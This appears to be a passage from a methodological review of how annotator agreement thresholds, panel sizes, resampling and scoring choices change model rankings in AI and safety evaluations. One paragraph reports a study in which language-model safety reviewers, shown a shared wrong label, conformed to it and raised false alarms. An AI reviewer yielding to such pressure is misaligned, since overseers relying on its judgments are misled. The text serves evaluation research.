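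Alpha should differ between these judges, since only the second can tell good explanations from bad ones. But the large difference depends on three messages. An evaluator would need the raw agreement and the number of messages with each score to interpret Gemini's lead. The same problem could affect safety tests in which almost all the replies that annotators label unanimously are harmless.

### Differences that the controls do not explain

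Some ranking reversals don't depend on a tiny contested band. On "what" ratings for commit messages, the original GPT-4 judge scores 0.87 on the unanimous messages and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 0.81. Claude scores higher in the middle band (0.63 to 0.51), on contested messages (0.35 to 0.15) and on the full set (0.54 to 0.41). An evaluator who kept only the unanimous messages would therefore rank GPT-4 first instead of Claude.

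GPT-4's lead on messages with unanimous ratings is based on only 34 messages, while Claude's lead on disputed messages is based on 366. The evidence for Claude's lead is therefore stronger.

One task in UPHELD was to decide whether two replies had the same content. UPHELD compared the yes-or-no judge on this task with BERTScore, an older program that measures how similar two texts are in meaning.

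| Items included | Yes-or-no judge | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| One rating was more common than any other | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| All five raters agreed | 0.83 | 0.65 |

The judge's correlation with the human ratings is 0.06 lower than BERTScore's under the looser rule and 0.18 higher under the stricter one. The selection effect on the human baseline can't explain this reversal, because the table contains no human baseline. However, the study uses different kinds of correlation for yes-or-no answers and numerical scores, so the two columns are not strictly comparable. When the task was to compare the style of the replies, BERTScore had the higher correlation under both rules.

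Evaluators can bias comparisons between models if they choose items by how models perform. HealthBench Hard, for example, contains conversations on which leading models did badly. Some of those failures will have been due to chance, so the models used to select the conversations may look worse than equally good models that were not used, and would probably do somewhat better if they answered again.

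A finding that is correct for contested items may also fail to hold for other items. In *Selection Shapes the Boundary*, Choi (2026) retested a pattern from the language-inference items that Nie and colleagues had relabelled. Nearly all of those items had originally split raters three to two. Raters had disagreed more on sentences with words such as "no", which change what follows from a statement. For example, "a dog is running" implies that an animal is running, but "no dog is running" doesn't imply that no animal is.

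The pattern disappeared in the full datasets those items came from. The differences in all seven comparisons were slightly in the opposite direction, but smaller than the minimum Choi had decided in advance would matter. The two studies measured disagreement on different scales, so Choi compares only the direction and rough size of the effects. A ranking of models on a dataset of contested items could likewise be specific to that dataset.

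As with the toxicity judges, a judge's bias affects the ranking of target models only if it differs between them. The judge in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* gave slightly lower scores than the average person, by 0.067, and its bias didn't differ significantly across the study's eight experimental conditions. However, with 168 images spread over those conditions, the test could have missed small differences in bias, which would matter if the conditions' scores were close.

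## Studies that resample raters and items

Two models may swap ranks when an evaluator raises the vote threshold from three to four, but they may also swap when five different people rate the same replies at the old threshold. If a new panel alone would reverse the pair one time in five, a single reversal between thresholds is weak evidence that the threshold matters. Researchers can estimate this risk by resampling, which means drawing random sets of raters or items from the data, ranking the models again on each draw, and counting how often the order changes.

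### Ranking stability and STABLEVAL

Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, define the stability of a ranking as

stability = average τ between the ranking from all raters and the ranking from a random subset of them

Here τ is Kendall's tau. It is the number of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, with the difference divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Six models form 15 pairs, so swapping two neighbours in one of two identical rankings lowers τ from 1 to 13/15, or 0.87.

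Majority vote can be unstable because one vote may decide a label. If five raters split three to two and two random raters drop out, the former minority wins 30% of the time. Bonagiri and colleagues state that a single item with a one-vote margin is enough to push stability below 1, but their proof also requires the models' scores to be close enough for the flipped label to change the ranking. In their analysis of QAGS, a set of 953 summary sentences with three yes-or-no ratings each, raters split two to one on 34.4% of sentences. Majority vote still ranked the two systems the same way in every resample, because one led by 26 points.

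STABLEVAL replaces the majority label with a credit between 0 and 1. It assumes that each response has a true quality level, such as incorrect, partly correct or correct, and that each rater has characteristic error rates. The method starts from majority labels, estimates the raters' error rates, uses them to revise the labels and repeats until the estimates settle. It then calculates

- Probability of level c = μ(c) × the product of π(y | c) over all raters, divided by the sum of the same expression over all levels
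- Credit = the sum over all levels of (probability of level c) × v(c)

Here μ(c) is how common level c is, π(y | c) is the probability that a given rater gives rating y to a response of level c, and v(c) is the value of that level, such as 0, 0.5 or 1. A model's score is its average credit.

Suppose good and bad responses are equally common. Two raters who are right 60% of the time call a response good, and a third who is right 90% of the time calls it bad. The response's credit, which is the probability that it is good, is 0.036 / (0.036 + 0.144) = 0.2, while majority vote gives it full credit. If all three raters were right 80% of the time, the credit would be 0.8.

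Bonagiri and colleagues tested the method on four datasets. The last two columns show the average standard deviation of a system's rank across resamples, so lower values mean more stable ranks.

| Dataset | Systems | Responses | Unanimous | Majority vote | STABLEVAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (chatbot answers) | 6 | 960 | 16.6% | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| ConvAbuse (abusive conversations) | 2 | 2,894 | 78.4% | 0 | 0 |
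| QAGS (accuracy of summaries) | 2 | 953 | 65.6% | 0 | 0 |
| MSLR (medical summaries) | 6 | 39 | 69.2% | 0.50 | 0.59 |

Only the MT-Bench results support STABLEVAL. ConvAbuse and QAGS each compare two systems with a wide gap between them, which leaves little room for the order to change. MSLR has two raters and no more than eight responses per system, and STABLEVAL was the least stable method on it. Even on MT-Bench, majority vote and STABLEVAL rank the six models identically when they use all the ratings. At the top of that ranking, how ties are counted matters more than the choice between these two methods. GPT-4 leads GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.847 to 0.840 when a tie earns half a point, but trails 0.930 to 0.939 when a tie counts as a win.

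The simulated tests also show that majority vote can rank models accurately. When 40% of the raters were adversarial, it put 98.8% of model pairs in the right order, compared with 99.8% for STABLEVAL. Its worst result in any test was 96.9%, for models close in quality, where STABLEVAL reached 97.6%. Dawid-Skene, an older method, also estimates raters' error rates but gives each item its single most probable label. It matched STABLEVAL's stability at every number of ratings per item, so the gain in stability seems to come from modelling the raters rather than from giving partial credit.

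The assumption of a true level is a serious limitation for alignment evaluations. STABLEVAL estimates raters' reliability largely from their agreement with other raters, so a rater who notices a harm that most people miss can appear unreliable. Bonagiri and colleagues warn that such models could obscure minority views. A stable ranking also isn't necessarily a good one, since ranking the models alphabetically would produce the same order every time.

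### Swapping the assessors of search engines

The classic evidence that rankings can stay stable when annotators disagree comes from search. At TREC, a series of evaluation workshops run by the US standards agency NIST, assessors judge which documents are relevant to a topic, and their judgments are used to rank search systems. Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, tested whether changing the assessors changed the ranking.

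Three assessors judged each topic, and NIST lists 14 assessors in total. According to Jung and Lease, Voorhees created new answer keys by picking one assessor for each topic. With 48 topics, that allows 3⁴⁸ different keys. NIST reports an average Kendall correlation of 0.938 between the resulting system rankings, so two keys put about 97% of pairs of systems in the same order on average.

Voorhees, in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, also compared the systems' scores under the union of the assessors' judgments, which counts a document as relevant if any assessor chose it, and under the intersection, which counts it only if all of them did. On a panel of three, these are vote thresholds of one and three. The absolute scores changed with the judgments used, but the order of the systems stayed much the same whether the judgments came from one assessor or a group. This is some of the best evidence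 that a ranking can stay about the same when the vote threshold changes, as well as when the panel changes.

Averaging explains much of this stability. A strict assessor lowers every system's score, so much of the effect cancels out when two systems are compared. One-off quirks also tend to cancel out over many topics. But a rater may consistently favour one model, for example because that rater dislikes refusals, and more items won't remove that bias. If every rater labels every item and the models' scores are averages over raters, then roughly

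variance of the lead = a/N + b/(NK) + c/K

where N is the number of items, K is the number of raters, a is the variance of the lead between items, b is the variance from raters' one-off quirks and c is the variance in raters' consistent leanings. Suppose the three standard deviations are 50, 50 and 5 points.

| Items | Raters | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 3.3 points |
| 5,000 | 5 | 2.4 points |
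| 500 | 50 | 2.4 points |
| 5,000 | 50 | 1.0 point |

With five raters, the standard error can't fall below 2.2 points, however many items they label. Voorhees's design spread the topics over 14 assessors, so the assessors' leanings could partly cancel out. A test in which the same three people label everything has much less protection against their leanings.

Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, repeated Voorhees's experiment on a newer TREC dataset with short passages and four grades of relevance. Two new assessors, drawn from eight researchers, judged passages for each query. Agreement was much lower than in Voorhees's study (an overlap of 0.15 instead of 0.36), but the average correlation between rankings was still 0.897. Parry and colleagues list the correlation in Voorhees's study as 0.890 rather than NIST's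 0.938, but the conclusion is the same with either figure.

A high overall correlation can hide changes at the top of the ranking, where evaluators usually look. Parry and colleagues found that some leading systems fell substantially under the new judgments, especially those built on or trained from closed language models. They suspect developers had overfitted their systems to the original assessors' opinions. The best systems score between 0.78 and 0.80 on this dataset, and human assessors treated as search systems reach only about 0.81, which leaves little room to distinguish between the best systems.

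For each pair of systems, Parry and colleagues use a *swap probability*, the share of resampled answer keys under which the less frequent winner scores higher. It is 0 when the same system always wins and 0.5 when each wins half the time. An evaluator could calculate it for two target models at a fixed vote threshold before interpreting a reversal in their ranking between thresholds.

### How many raters an item needs

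Most panels have three to five raters. In *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation*, Pandita and Homan (2026) trace this habit to research on labelling training data, where the goal is not to tell two models apart.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, used simulations to find out how many ratings are needed to compare two models reliably. They fitted statistical models to real ratings, then created a model A that gives ratings in the same proportions as people and a slightly distorted model B. A good test should find that A is better. When the models were compared on mean absolute error (the average gap between a model's mean rating of an item and the raters' mean), a test with 1,000 items needed at least 25 ratings per item for a significant result. The models also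 gave 25 ratings per item, so the requirement applies to their outputs as well as to the raters.

The best way to spend an annotation budget depends on the measure. Mean absolute error benefits from more ratings per item because they make each item's average more precise. A count of the items on which model A is closer to the raters than model B benefits more from extra items. For example, if A's error on an item moves from 0.10 to 0.11 and B's stays at 0.12, A is still closer, so the count doesn't change.

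Homan and colleagues treated ratings of different items as independent, as if each person rated only one item. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption. They resampled real ratings and kept track of each rater across items, so that a strict rater remained strict. For DICES, they drew from its 123 raters. For a set of social media comments rated for toxicity, they drew whole batches of comments that the same people had rated.

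The table shows the smallest number of ratings that gave a significant result when 30% of model B's answers were perturbed at random, and the best panel size for that number of ratings.

| Dataset and measure | Raters not followed | Raters followed |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, mean absolute error | 1,000 ratings, 40 per item | 1,000 ratings, 100 per item |
| DICES, accuracy | 5,000 ratings, 40 per item | 5,000 ratings, 40 per item |
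| Toxicity, mean absolute error | 500 ratings, 9 per item | 1,000 ratings, 20 per item |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 500 ratings, 1 per item | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item |

Tracking individual raters raised the best panel size for mean absolute error from 40 to 100 on DICES and from 9 to 20 on the toxicity set. When the researchers perturbed only 20% of model B's answers, the increases were smaller, from 80 to 100 on DICES and from 8 to 10 on the toxicity set, but both tests needed more than twice as many ratings.

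These panel sizes may not carry over to an alignment evaluation. With 1,000 ratings, a panel of 100 covers only 10 conversations. That can be enough in the simulation because model B's faults are spread at random over all the items. A real model may fail only on a few kinds of request, and 10 conversations could miss them all. The toxicity dataset also has only five raters per comment, so the researchers had to count some raters more than once to simulate larger panels. The best panel size for DICES may be above 100, the largest they tried.

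Small panels of three to five raters are often an efficient choice for measuring models' accuracy against majority labels. Pandita and Homan report that one or two ratings per item worked best for accuracy on four of five datasets. Soft labels need larger panels, because five raters give only a rough estimate of how opinion divides. For measures that compare full distributions, Pandita and Homan found that 1,000 ratings or fewer in total can be enough to tell two models apart, provided each item has more than ten. With small panels, many items also end up in the wrong agreement band, whichever measure the evaluator uses.

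### Error bars at high inclusion thresholds

A strict inclusion threshold adds to this uncertainty by leaving fewer items. If the remaining items are otherwise similar, the error bars widen by the square root of the factor by which the number of items shrinks. In *HATS*, requiring unanimity leaves 371 of 1,000 items, so the error bars become about 1.6 times as wide. On MT-Bench, requiring unanimity would leave about 27 of the 160 responses per model if each model lost the same share, and the error bars would be 2.5 times as wide.

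Scoring only the clear items increases the standard error of one model's lead over another, but by less if the models rarely differ on those items. Suppose two models are about equally good and differ on 20% of 1,000 items, meaning that exactly one of them is right. The standard error of the lead is then 1.4 percentage points. On 371 clear items, it rises to 2.3 points if the models still differ on 20%, but only to 1.6 points if they differ on 10%. A 3-point lead would be about two standard errors on the full test, but only 1.3 on the clear items if the models still differ on 20% of them.

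These figures are based on a fixed list of remaining items, although a new panel would agree on different items. Resampling can account for this only if the evaluator reapplies the inclusion threshold in every draw. Even then, the common method of drawing five raters with replacement from the original five overstates agreement. An item with a four-to-one split becomes unanimous in 33% of draws because the dissenter is left out, while a unanimous item always stays unanimous. Using raters who weren't on the original panel would give a fairer test.

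### How reliable each vote threshold is

An evaluator with larger panels can directly measure how reliable each vote threshold is. Haider, Eger and colleagues (2020) did this in *PO-EMO*, a study of the emotions that poems evoke. Ten crowdworkers read each of 59 four-line stanzas and chose from nine emotions, such as sadness or suspense. The researchers repeatedly drew two groups of five raters and, within each group, assigned an emotion to a stanza if enough members had chosen it. They then measured agreement between the two groups' labels with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance.

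| Votes needed, of 5 | Average kappa between groups | Average number of stanzas with the label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 31.7 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 2.4 |
| 5 | −0.04 | 1.3 |

The groups agree most when two or three votes are required. The averages make the choice between those two thresholds look clearer than it is, because they include annoyance, which has a kappa of 0.66 at three votes even though only 1.35 stanzas received that label on average. Without annoyance, agreement is slightly higher at two votes. Agreement at every threshold is also low compared with the kappa of about 0.70 between two trained raters who labelled the poems line by line.

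The method resembles the split-panel control that He and colleagues used for model judges, but here it tests the labels. The best threshold may differ between poetry and harmfulness, because a threshold is least reliable for items whose level of support is close to it. The table shows how often two random panels of five would give an item different labels.

| Share of people who would call it harmful | 1 vote needed | 3 votes needed | 5 votes needed |
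|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 6% | 50% | 6% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 11% | 44% |

If most of the contested replies in a safety test are ones that about 20% of people object to, labeling a reply harmful when at least one rater objects gives unreliable labels. Requiring three objections makes the labels much steadier. Requiring five makes them appear steadier still, but only because almost none of these replies are then labeled harmful. Kappa helps reveal this problem because agreement that comes from rarely using a label raises it very little.

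Reliable labels don't guarantee a reliable ranking, so an evaluator can extend the method by using the labels from each half of a panel to rank the target models at every threshold. If the order of two models differs between the halves at a threshold of one as often as it differs between thresholds of one and three, the evaluator hasn't shown that the threshold matters for that pair.

### Reversals from prompts and scoring settings

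Rankings can also change when the raters and the threshold stay the same. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested three small open models, from the Qwen, Mistral and Yi families, on five alignment benchmarks with fixed answer keys. They varied the wording of the prompt, the randomness of the model's answers, the number of worked examples in the prompt and the scoring method. One scoring method takes the answer from the text the model writes, and the other takes the listed answer to which the model assigns the highest probability.

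For each pair of models, the researchers calculated the share of settings in which the model that won less often was ahead. Like the swap probability, this share can be at most 50%. The table gives the highest share for any pair.

| Benchmark | Subject | Settings | Highest share | Orders of the three models, of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | truthfulness | 48 | 48% | 5 |
| BBQ | social bias | 48 | 44% | 4 |
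| ToxiGen | implicit hate | 48 | 35% | 5 |
| XSTest | needless refusals | 48 | 29% | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | social bias | 12 | 25% | 3 |

On XSTest, an evaluator could rank the three models in any order by choosing the settings. Some of these reversals occur because the settings measure different things. On TruthfulQA, the share falls from 48% to 36% when every score comes from written answers, and the order never changes when every score comes from answer probabilities. On CrowS-Pairs, there are no reversals when the prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning is excluded.

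Li and colleagues used one fixed set of about 300 items per benchmark and counted a reversal even when the gap was a single item, so the shares don't show how many reversals involve differences large enough to matter. Stronger models with wider gaps between them might also be more stable.

Even so, these reversals make it risky to compare a score from one paper at a majority threshold with a score from another at a unanimous threshold. The papers may also use different prompts or scoring methods, and either could explain a change in the order. To isolate the effect of the threshold, an evaluator has to save each model's outputs and score the same outputs, with the same ratings, at every threshold.

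## How to present results across agreement levels

An evaluator who has scored the same outputs at every agreement threshold can report the score at one threshold, a table of scores by agreement band, or a curve across all thresholds. They can also report a score against soft labels, which needs no threshold, or combine these formats.

### One cutoff fixed in advance

A single cutoff works best when the result leads to a yes-or-no decision. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, gives each system one overall grade because some of its readers are non-specialists deciding whether to release or buy a system. Its developers designed the automatic evaluators to mark as few unsafe replies as possible as safe. They therefore preferred the opposite mistake, marking safe replies as unsafe, but this preference can be made public before testing starts.

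Many cutoffs have little justification beyond habit. *ECHO* (2025), a method for anticipating harms from AI, keeps a type of harm if at least half the raters chose it, and cites common practice as the reason. If no harm reaches half, it keeps the one chosen most often, so the results can include harms that fewer than half the raters chose.

Evaluators can also base a cutoff on expert judgment. In *CleanPatrick*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025) had medical crowdworkers check 16,577 skin photographs for faults such as wrong diagnoses and duplicates. A statistical model turned the votes into a probability that each image was faulty. Dermatologists then checked samples from across the range, and the researchers placed the cutoff where the experts began to confirm more faults. The cutoff was between 0.72 and 0.77, depending on the type of fault, well above the usual 0.5.

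However carefully an evaluator chooses the cutoff, a single score doesn't show whether a slightly different cutoff would have changed the ranking.

### A table by agreement band

Bands are most useful when an overall score hides a difference between clear and contested items. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, trained three classifiers on the hate-speech dataset HateXplain. The first learned from majority labels, the second learned from soft labels, and the third learned to predict each of 106 raters' labels separately and averaged the predictions. The table shows how often each classifier matched the majority label.

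| Trained on | All posts | Raters agreed | Raters disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 69.1% | 80.1% | 57.9% |
| Soft labels | 69.1% | 80.2% | 57.7% |
| Individual raters' labels | 68.8% | 82.6% | 54.5% |

The classifiers look the same overall, but when results are split by agreement level, the one trained on individual raters does best where annotators agree and worst where they disagree.

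This may be a real reversal, but the published figures aren't enough to tell. The researchers tested whether each classifier did worse on disputed posts, but not whether the classifiers differed from each other within a band. Each band has about 950 posts. If exactly one of two classifiers was right on 15% of them, the gaps of 2.5 and 3.4 points between the first and last rows would be about 2.0 and 2.7 standard errors. The strength of the evidence depends on the actual percentage, which can be found only by comparing the two classifiers' results post by post.

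The main weakness of bands is that they split the data into small groups whose boundaries someone has to choose. Any human baseline reported within a band also has to be protected from the selection effect.

### A curve over every threshold

Plotting each model's score against the minimum level of annotator agreement shows where two models' scores cross, if they do, without requiring a single cutoff or a set of bands. This works best with large annotator panels, which allow many thresholds. Readers also need to know how much of the test set remains at each threshold.

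Gröger and colleagues plot the AUROC of several fault-finding programs against a minimum number of votes and list the share of images that remain. These are the results for the two programs that were best at finding wrong diagnoses. AUROC is given as a percentage, so guessing scores 50.

| Minimum votes on an image | Images kept | SelfClean | BHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 58.3 | 56.0 |
| 5 | 97.5% | 58.1 | 55.9 |
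| 7 | 78.6% | 56.8 | 55.0 |
| 10 | 39.2% | 52.7 | 52.2 |
| 15 | 1.1% | 31.7 | 57.4 |

The cutoff here is the number of people who voted on an image, not how much they agreed. The labelling platform collected more votes on images that were slow to reach a consensus, so a higher cutoff leaves a more contested set of images, which is the opposite of what a higher inclusion threshold does.

SelfClean leads until the last row, where BHN overtakes it by 26 points on about 180 images. The researchers attribute this to the small sample. A gap that large is more than chance would usually produce, unless very few of those images had wrong diagnoses. But the table has no confidence intervals, and this is the most extreme of six cutoffs, so the reversal is a reason to collect more votes on contested images rather than a finding. The researchers also write that the ranking is the same at every cutoff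 up to ten, but two weaker programs swap places at ten, though by only 0.2 points.

A curve can look more convincing than it is because neighbouring points share most of their items. A lead that persists over several thresholds may come from the same few items each time.

### A score against soft labels

A soft-label score is the best choice for evaluating whether a model reflects the spread of opinion. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) argues that accuracy against the majority label penalises models for expressing justified uncertainty, and that the two kinds of score measure different things. Its soft-label conclusions also held when models trained on the labels of 80 raters were scored against 20 other raters.

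The choice between ordinary and soft scores can change a ranking even when a curve suggests it is stable. When Lionetti and colleagues scored the *CleanPatrick* programs with soft average precision, SelfClean stayed first at finding wrong diagnoses, but BHN dropped from second place to near the bottom. The researchers recommend publishing both scores side by side and commenting on any change in rank.

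Soft labels have two drawbacks. First, they treat a rater's mistake as a real opinion. If one of five raters clicks the wrong button on an obvious case, the label becomes 80%, and a model that is rightly certain loses points. Second, they don't show what would happen at the cutoff a product uses. As with the toxicity judges, an estimate can be close to the raters' share and still fall on the wrong side of the cutoff.

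### What a threshold stands for

These choices reflect a disagreement about what raters' votes mean. Majority rule gives each rater's vote equal weight, which is fair only among the people who happen to be on the panel. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) points out that a majority vote often obscures the views of the group that a statement targets. It proposes predicting how members of that group would rate the statement and using the prediction as separate evidence about whether the majority is mistaken.

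Muhumuza and colleagues likewise argue that majority voting overrules people who draw the line between offence and hatred differently. HateXplain's raters highlighted the words that led to their decision, so their highlights can help show whether dissenters misread the post. On posts that raters called either hateful or offensive, 58.2% of the pairs who chose different labels had more than half of their combined highlighted words in common, and some highlighted exactly the same words. This fits a difference in standards better than careless reading, although the researchers accept that they can't rule out mistakes with three raters per post.

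Requiring unanimity is meant to prevent false alarms, but it also misses harm, as the example of rare hate speech showed. Its protection against false alarms also depends on raters making their mistakes independently. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026) tested six language models as reviewers. When they all saw a message with the same wrong label, the average reviewer's false-alarm rate rose to 87.5% and the majority vote's rose to 100%. Requiring all six votes would not have solved the problem, because an average of 87.5% means that all six agreed on a false alarm at least a quarter of the time.

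A threshold of one or two votes protects a minority that may recognise a harm others miss, but the lone objector may not belong to that minority. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared raters from the group a post was about with raters from outside it. Outsiders more often missed harm that group members saw in posts about Asian people, but they gave higher toxicity ratings than members did to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. A low threshold would count those outsiders' objections too. To protect a particular group, an evaluator therefore has to know who objected, not just how many people did.

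Perspectivist researchers reject a single reference for subjective questions. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) defines subjectivity as the existence of several valid ground truths. It distinguishes weak perspectivism, which includes different views only when people label the data, from strong perspectivism, which also aims to include them in the model's output. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) describes perspectivists as preferring to evaluate against individual labels rather than a pooled standard.

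In *Architectural Sweet Spots for Modeling Human Label Variation*, Heinisch, Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) train models to predict how each rater would judge the quality of an argument. They calculate F1 for each rater against that rater's own labels, then average the results. Models that learned which raters resemble one another scored up to 43% higher than a model trained on majority labels.

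However, this approach may work least well for dissenters. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found larger errors for raters who disagreed more with others, but the amount of data from each rater made no significant difference. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) adds that the approach suits evaluative questions, such as whether a text is toxic, better than factual ones, where it may treat noise as a point of view.

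A practical objection is that a deployed filter must either block a message or let it through, so someone has to choose a cutoff whatever they think about ground truth. Kraus and Kroll, who defend disagreement as a signal, faced this problem when they chose between two filters for a company's AI assistant. Of 7,795 questions from a dataset that includes controversial topics, 988 were flagged only by the stricter filter and 23 only by the other. They asked 80 people to rate 50 of the 988. Agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21), but most ratings leaned towards calling the questions subjective or value-based, so Kraus and Kroll chose the stricter filter.

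Their study also shows how easily a cutoff can be based on the wrong question. Survey respondents judged whether each question called for a subjective or value-based response, not whether the assistant should refuse it. Someone might call a question about religion subjective and still want the assistant to answer it.

A product may need a single cutoff, but its evaluation can report results at several. A company can plot the results across agreement levels and mark the cutoff it uses on the curve. The harm from each kind of mistake is a better guide to that cutoff than a general theory of voting. Failing to block instructions for a weapon is worse than refusing a harmless chemistry question, so one annotator's vote may be enough to justify blocking in that case. Blocking a political opinion may call for near-unanimity.

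### Picking the flattering threshold

Publishing results at many thresholds also creates an opportunity for abuse, because a developer can advertise whichever threshold gives its model the best score. *GardenBench* (2026), which reviews concerns about benchmark transparency, notes that model providers often publish their own evaluations selectively.

Yang and Chen (2026) study a similar problem in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* They cite earlier work showing that Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a public ranking platform before releasing the best one. The top variant's score is usually due partly to luck, so its lead looks larger than it is. The size of this error depends on how similar the variants are. Yang and Chen calculate that 27 related variants can be equivalent to 5 to 19 independent ones.

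Testing at several agreement thresholds makes a false lead more likely. If two models are equally good, a developer who runs five independent tests has about a 12% chance of finding a significant lead for its own model in at least one, compared with 2.5% for a single test. Thresholds applied to the same data select overlapping items, so the chance with five thresholds is between those two figures.

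Developers can also bias the results by choosing which ones to publish. In the earlier example of models A and B, A's developer could publish only the results on clear items and B's developer only those on the full test. Both scores would be correct, and no statistical correction would remove the bias. The remedy is to name the main threshold and the reason for it before testing, then publish the results at every other threshold too. Readers can then tell whether the main one is unusually favourable.

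### Human-Ceiling Agreement

Sometimes an evaluator needs one number to rank many judges. He and colleagues propose *Human-Ceiling Agreement* (HCA), which uses individual ratings instead of a pooled label and gives less weight to contested items instead of removing them. For each item, let

- C = average distance between two raters' scores
- D = average distance between the judge's score and a rater's score
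- R = average distance between a random score and a rater's score
- w = R − C, or 0 if that is negative

Then

HCA = sum of w(R − D) / sum of w(R − C)

The random scores have the same overall distribution as the human ratings. A judge gets 0 if it is no closer to the raters than random scores are, and 1 if it is as close to them as they are to each other. The weight w is largest when raters agree much more closely than chance, and zero when they are as far apart as random scores would be.

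He and colleagues give an example with three raters, a scale from 1 to 5 and all scores equally common overall.

| Ratings | Judge's score | C | R | D | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 4 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 4 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1, 3, 5 | any | 2.67 | 1.73 | – | 0 |

The judge's HCA is (2 × 1 + 0.67 × 1) / (2 × 2 + 0.67 × 0.67) = 0.60, so the judge is 60% of the way from random scoring to human agreement.

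The weights change which items most affect the score. In the ratings of how well commit messages explain "why", contested messages are 50% of the items but carry 17% of the weight. In the "what" ratings, the 34 unanimous messages are 8.5% of the items but carry 46% of the weight.

HCA avoids a hand-set cutoff, but its weights can favor one model over another. If the two labels in the A and B example are equally common, each four-to-one item has a fifth of the weight of a unanimous one, and the three-to-two items have none. B matches more majority labels on the full test, but all of its advantage is on the three-to-two items, so A scores 0.93 and B scores 0.83.

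A score above 1 also needs care. On code readability, CodeVisionary, a judge made up of cooperating models, scores 1.13. He et al. warn that this means its ratings are closer to the individual human ratings than those are to each other, not that it judges readability better. Raters agreed so little on that benchmark that the results that would score 0 and 1 are close together. The researchers recommend publishing HCA with a table of results by agreement band, which would also reveal a case like B's.

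### A model report

The A and B example can show what a full report might contain. Suppose a sixth rater also labels all 100 items but has no part in sorting them or setting the majority label. Brackets contain 95% intervals.

| Agreement | Items | A | B | Only A right | Only B right | A's lead in points | Sixth rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 40 | 95% (83 to 99) | 90% (77 to 96) | 3 | 1 | +5 (−6 to +15) | 98% |
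| 4 of 5 | 30 | 80% (63 to 90) | 80% (63 to 90) | 3 | 3 | 0 (−16 to +16) | 80% |
| 3 of 5 | 30 | 50% (33 to 67) | 70% (52 to 83) | 3 | 9 | −20 (−40 to +2) | 57% |
| All | 100 | 77% (68 to 84) | 81% (72 to 87) | 9 | 13 | −4 (−13 to +5) | 80% |

The results table gives each agreement level as k of n annotators, because "high agreement" could mean three of three or five of nine. The levels don't overlap, so readers can combine rows to get the result for any minimum level of agreement.

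The lead has its own interval because both models answered the same items. Items that both got right or both got wrong don't help determine which model is better. McNemar's test, which Kraus and Kroll used to compare their filters, therefore counts only the items that one model got right and the other got wrong. Comparing the separate intervals for A and B would ignore that the items are shared and could miss a real difference.

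The sixth rater supplies the held-out rater baseline. If the evaluator instead held out each of the original five in turn and settled ties by a coin toss, the last column would show 100%, 80% and 30% in the three bands, however skilled the raters were. With six raters, an evaluator can hold out each one in turn, re-sort the items each time and average the results, so that the baseline doesn't depend on one person.

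Showing each person's score is useful too. In *Same Clip, Different Moment*, Vasileva (2026) tested how well six models noticed developing danger in videos, mostly from dashcams. On a measure where guessing gives 0.5, three human raters scored 0.76, 0.68 and 0.77. The two best models did about as well as the weakest rater and worse than the other two, which the human average of 0.73 alone would not show.

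### When to declare a rank reversal

In the model report, A leads on unanimous items and B leads on the most divided ones, but both intervals include zero. The evaluator should report that the evidence doesn't establish an order in any band. A claim that the ranking reverses should meet three conditions:

- One model's lead is clear of zero at one level, and the other model's lead is clear of zero at another.
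- Both leads remain clear of zero after a correction for the number of levels tested.
- The same reversal appears with a separate panel.

Requiring a clear lead in both directions matters because most small leads are uncertain. Yang and Chen checked 394 leads of one model over the next on a public leaderboard and found that 391 lacked statistical support, even before any correction for hidden selection.

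The simplest correction is to divide the permitted 5% error rate by the number of levels. This gives 98.3% intervals for three bands and 99% intervals for five thresholds. He et al. used a less strict method, which limits the expected share of false findings among all findings. That method suits a search for patterns, but the stricter correction is better for a headline claim.

This rule requires more data than most tests have. If the true leads and the share of items on which A and B differ matched the table, the evaluator would need about 410 unanimous items and 95 three-to-two items for an 80% chance of confirming each lead. The unanimous band needs more items because its lead is only 5 points.

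A separate panel is necessary because the intervals account for the choice of items but not the choice of raters. The new panel should both label the items and sort them into bands. The evaluator now has only two levels to test, so the correction can be smaller.

If a new panel is too expensive, ranking the models against each existing annotator gives a partial check. *DelegationBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents know when to ask before acting, ranks ten models this way against three annotators. The models' scores vary widely between annotators, but their rankings are more alike. One pair of annotators gives rankings with a correlation of 0.891, though a correlation that high is still possible when two models three places apart swap positions.

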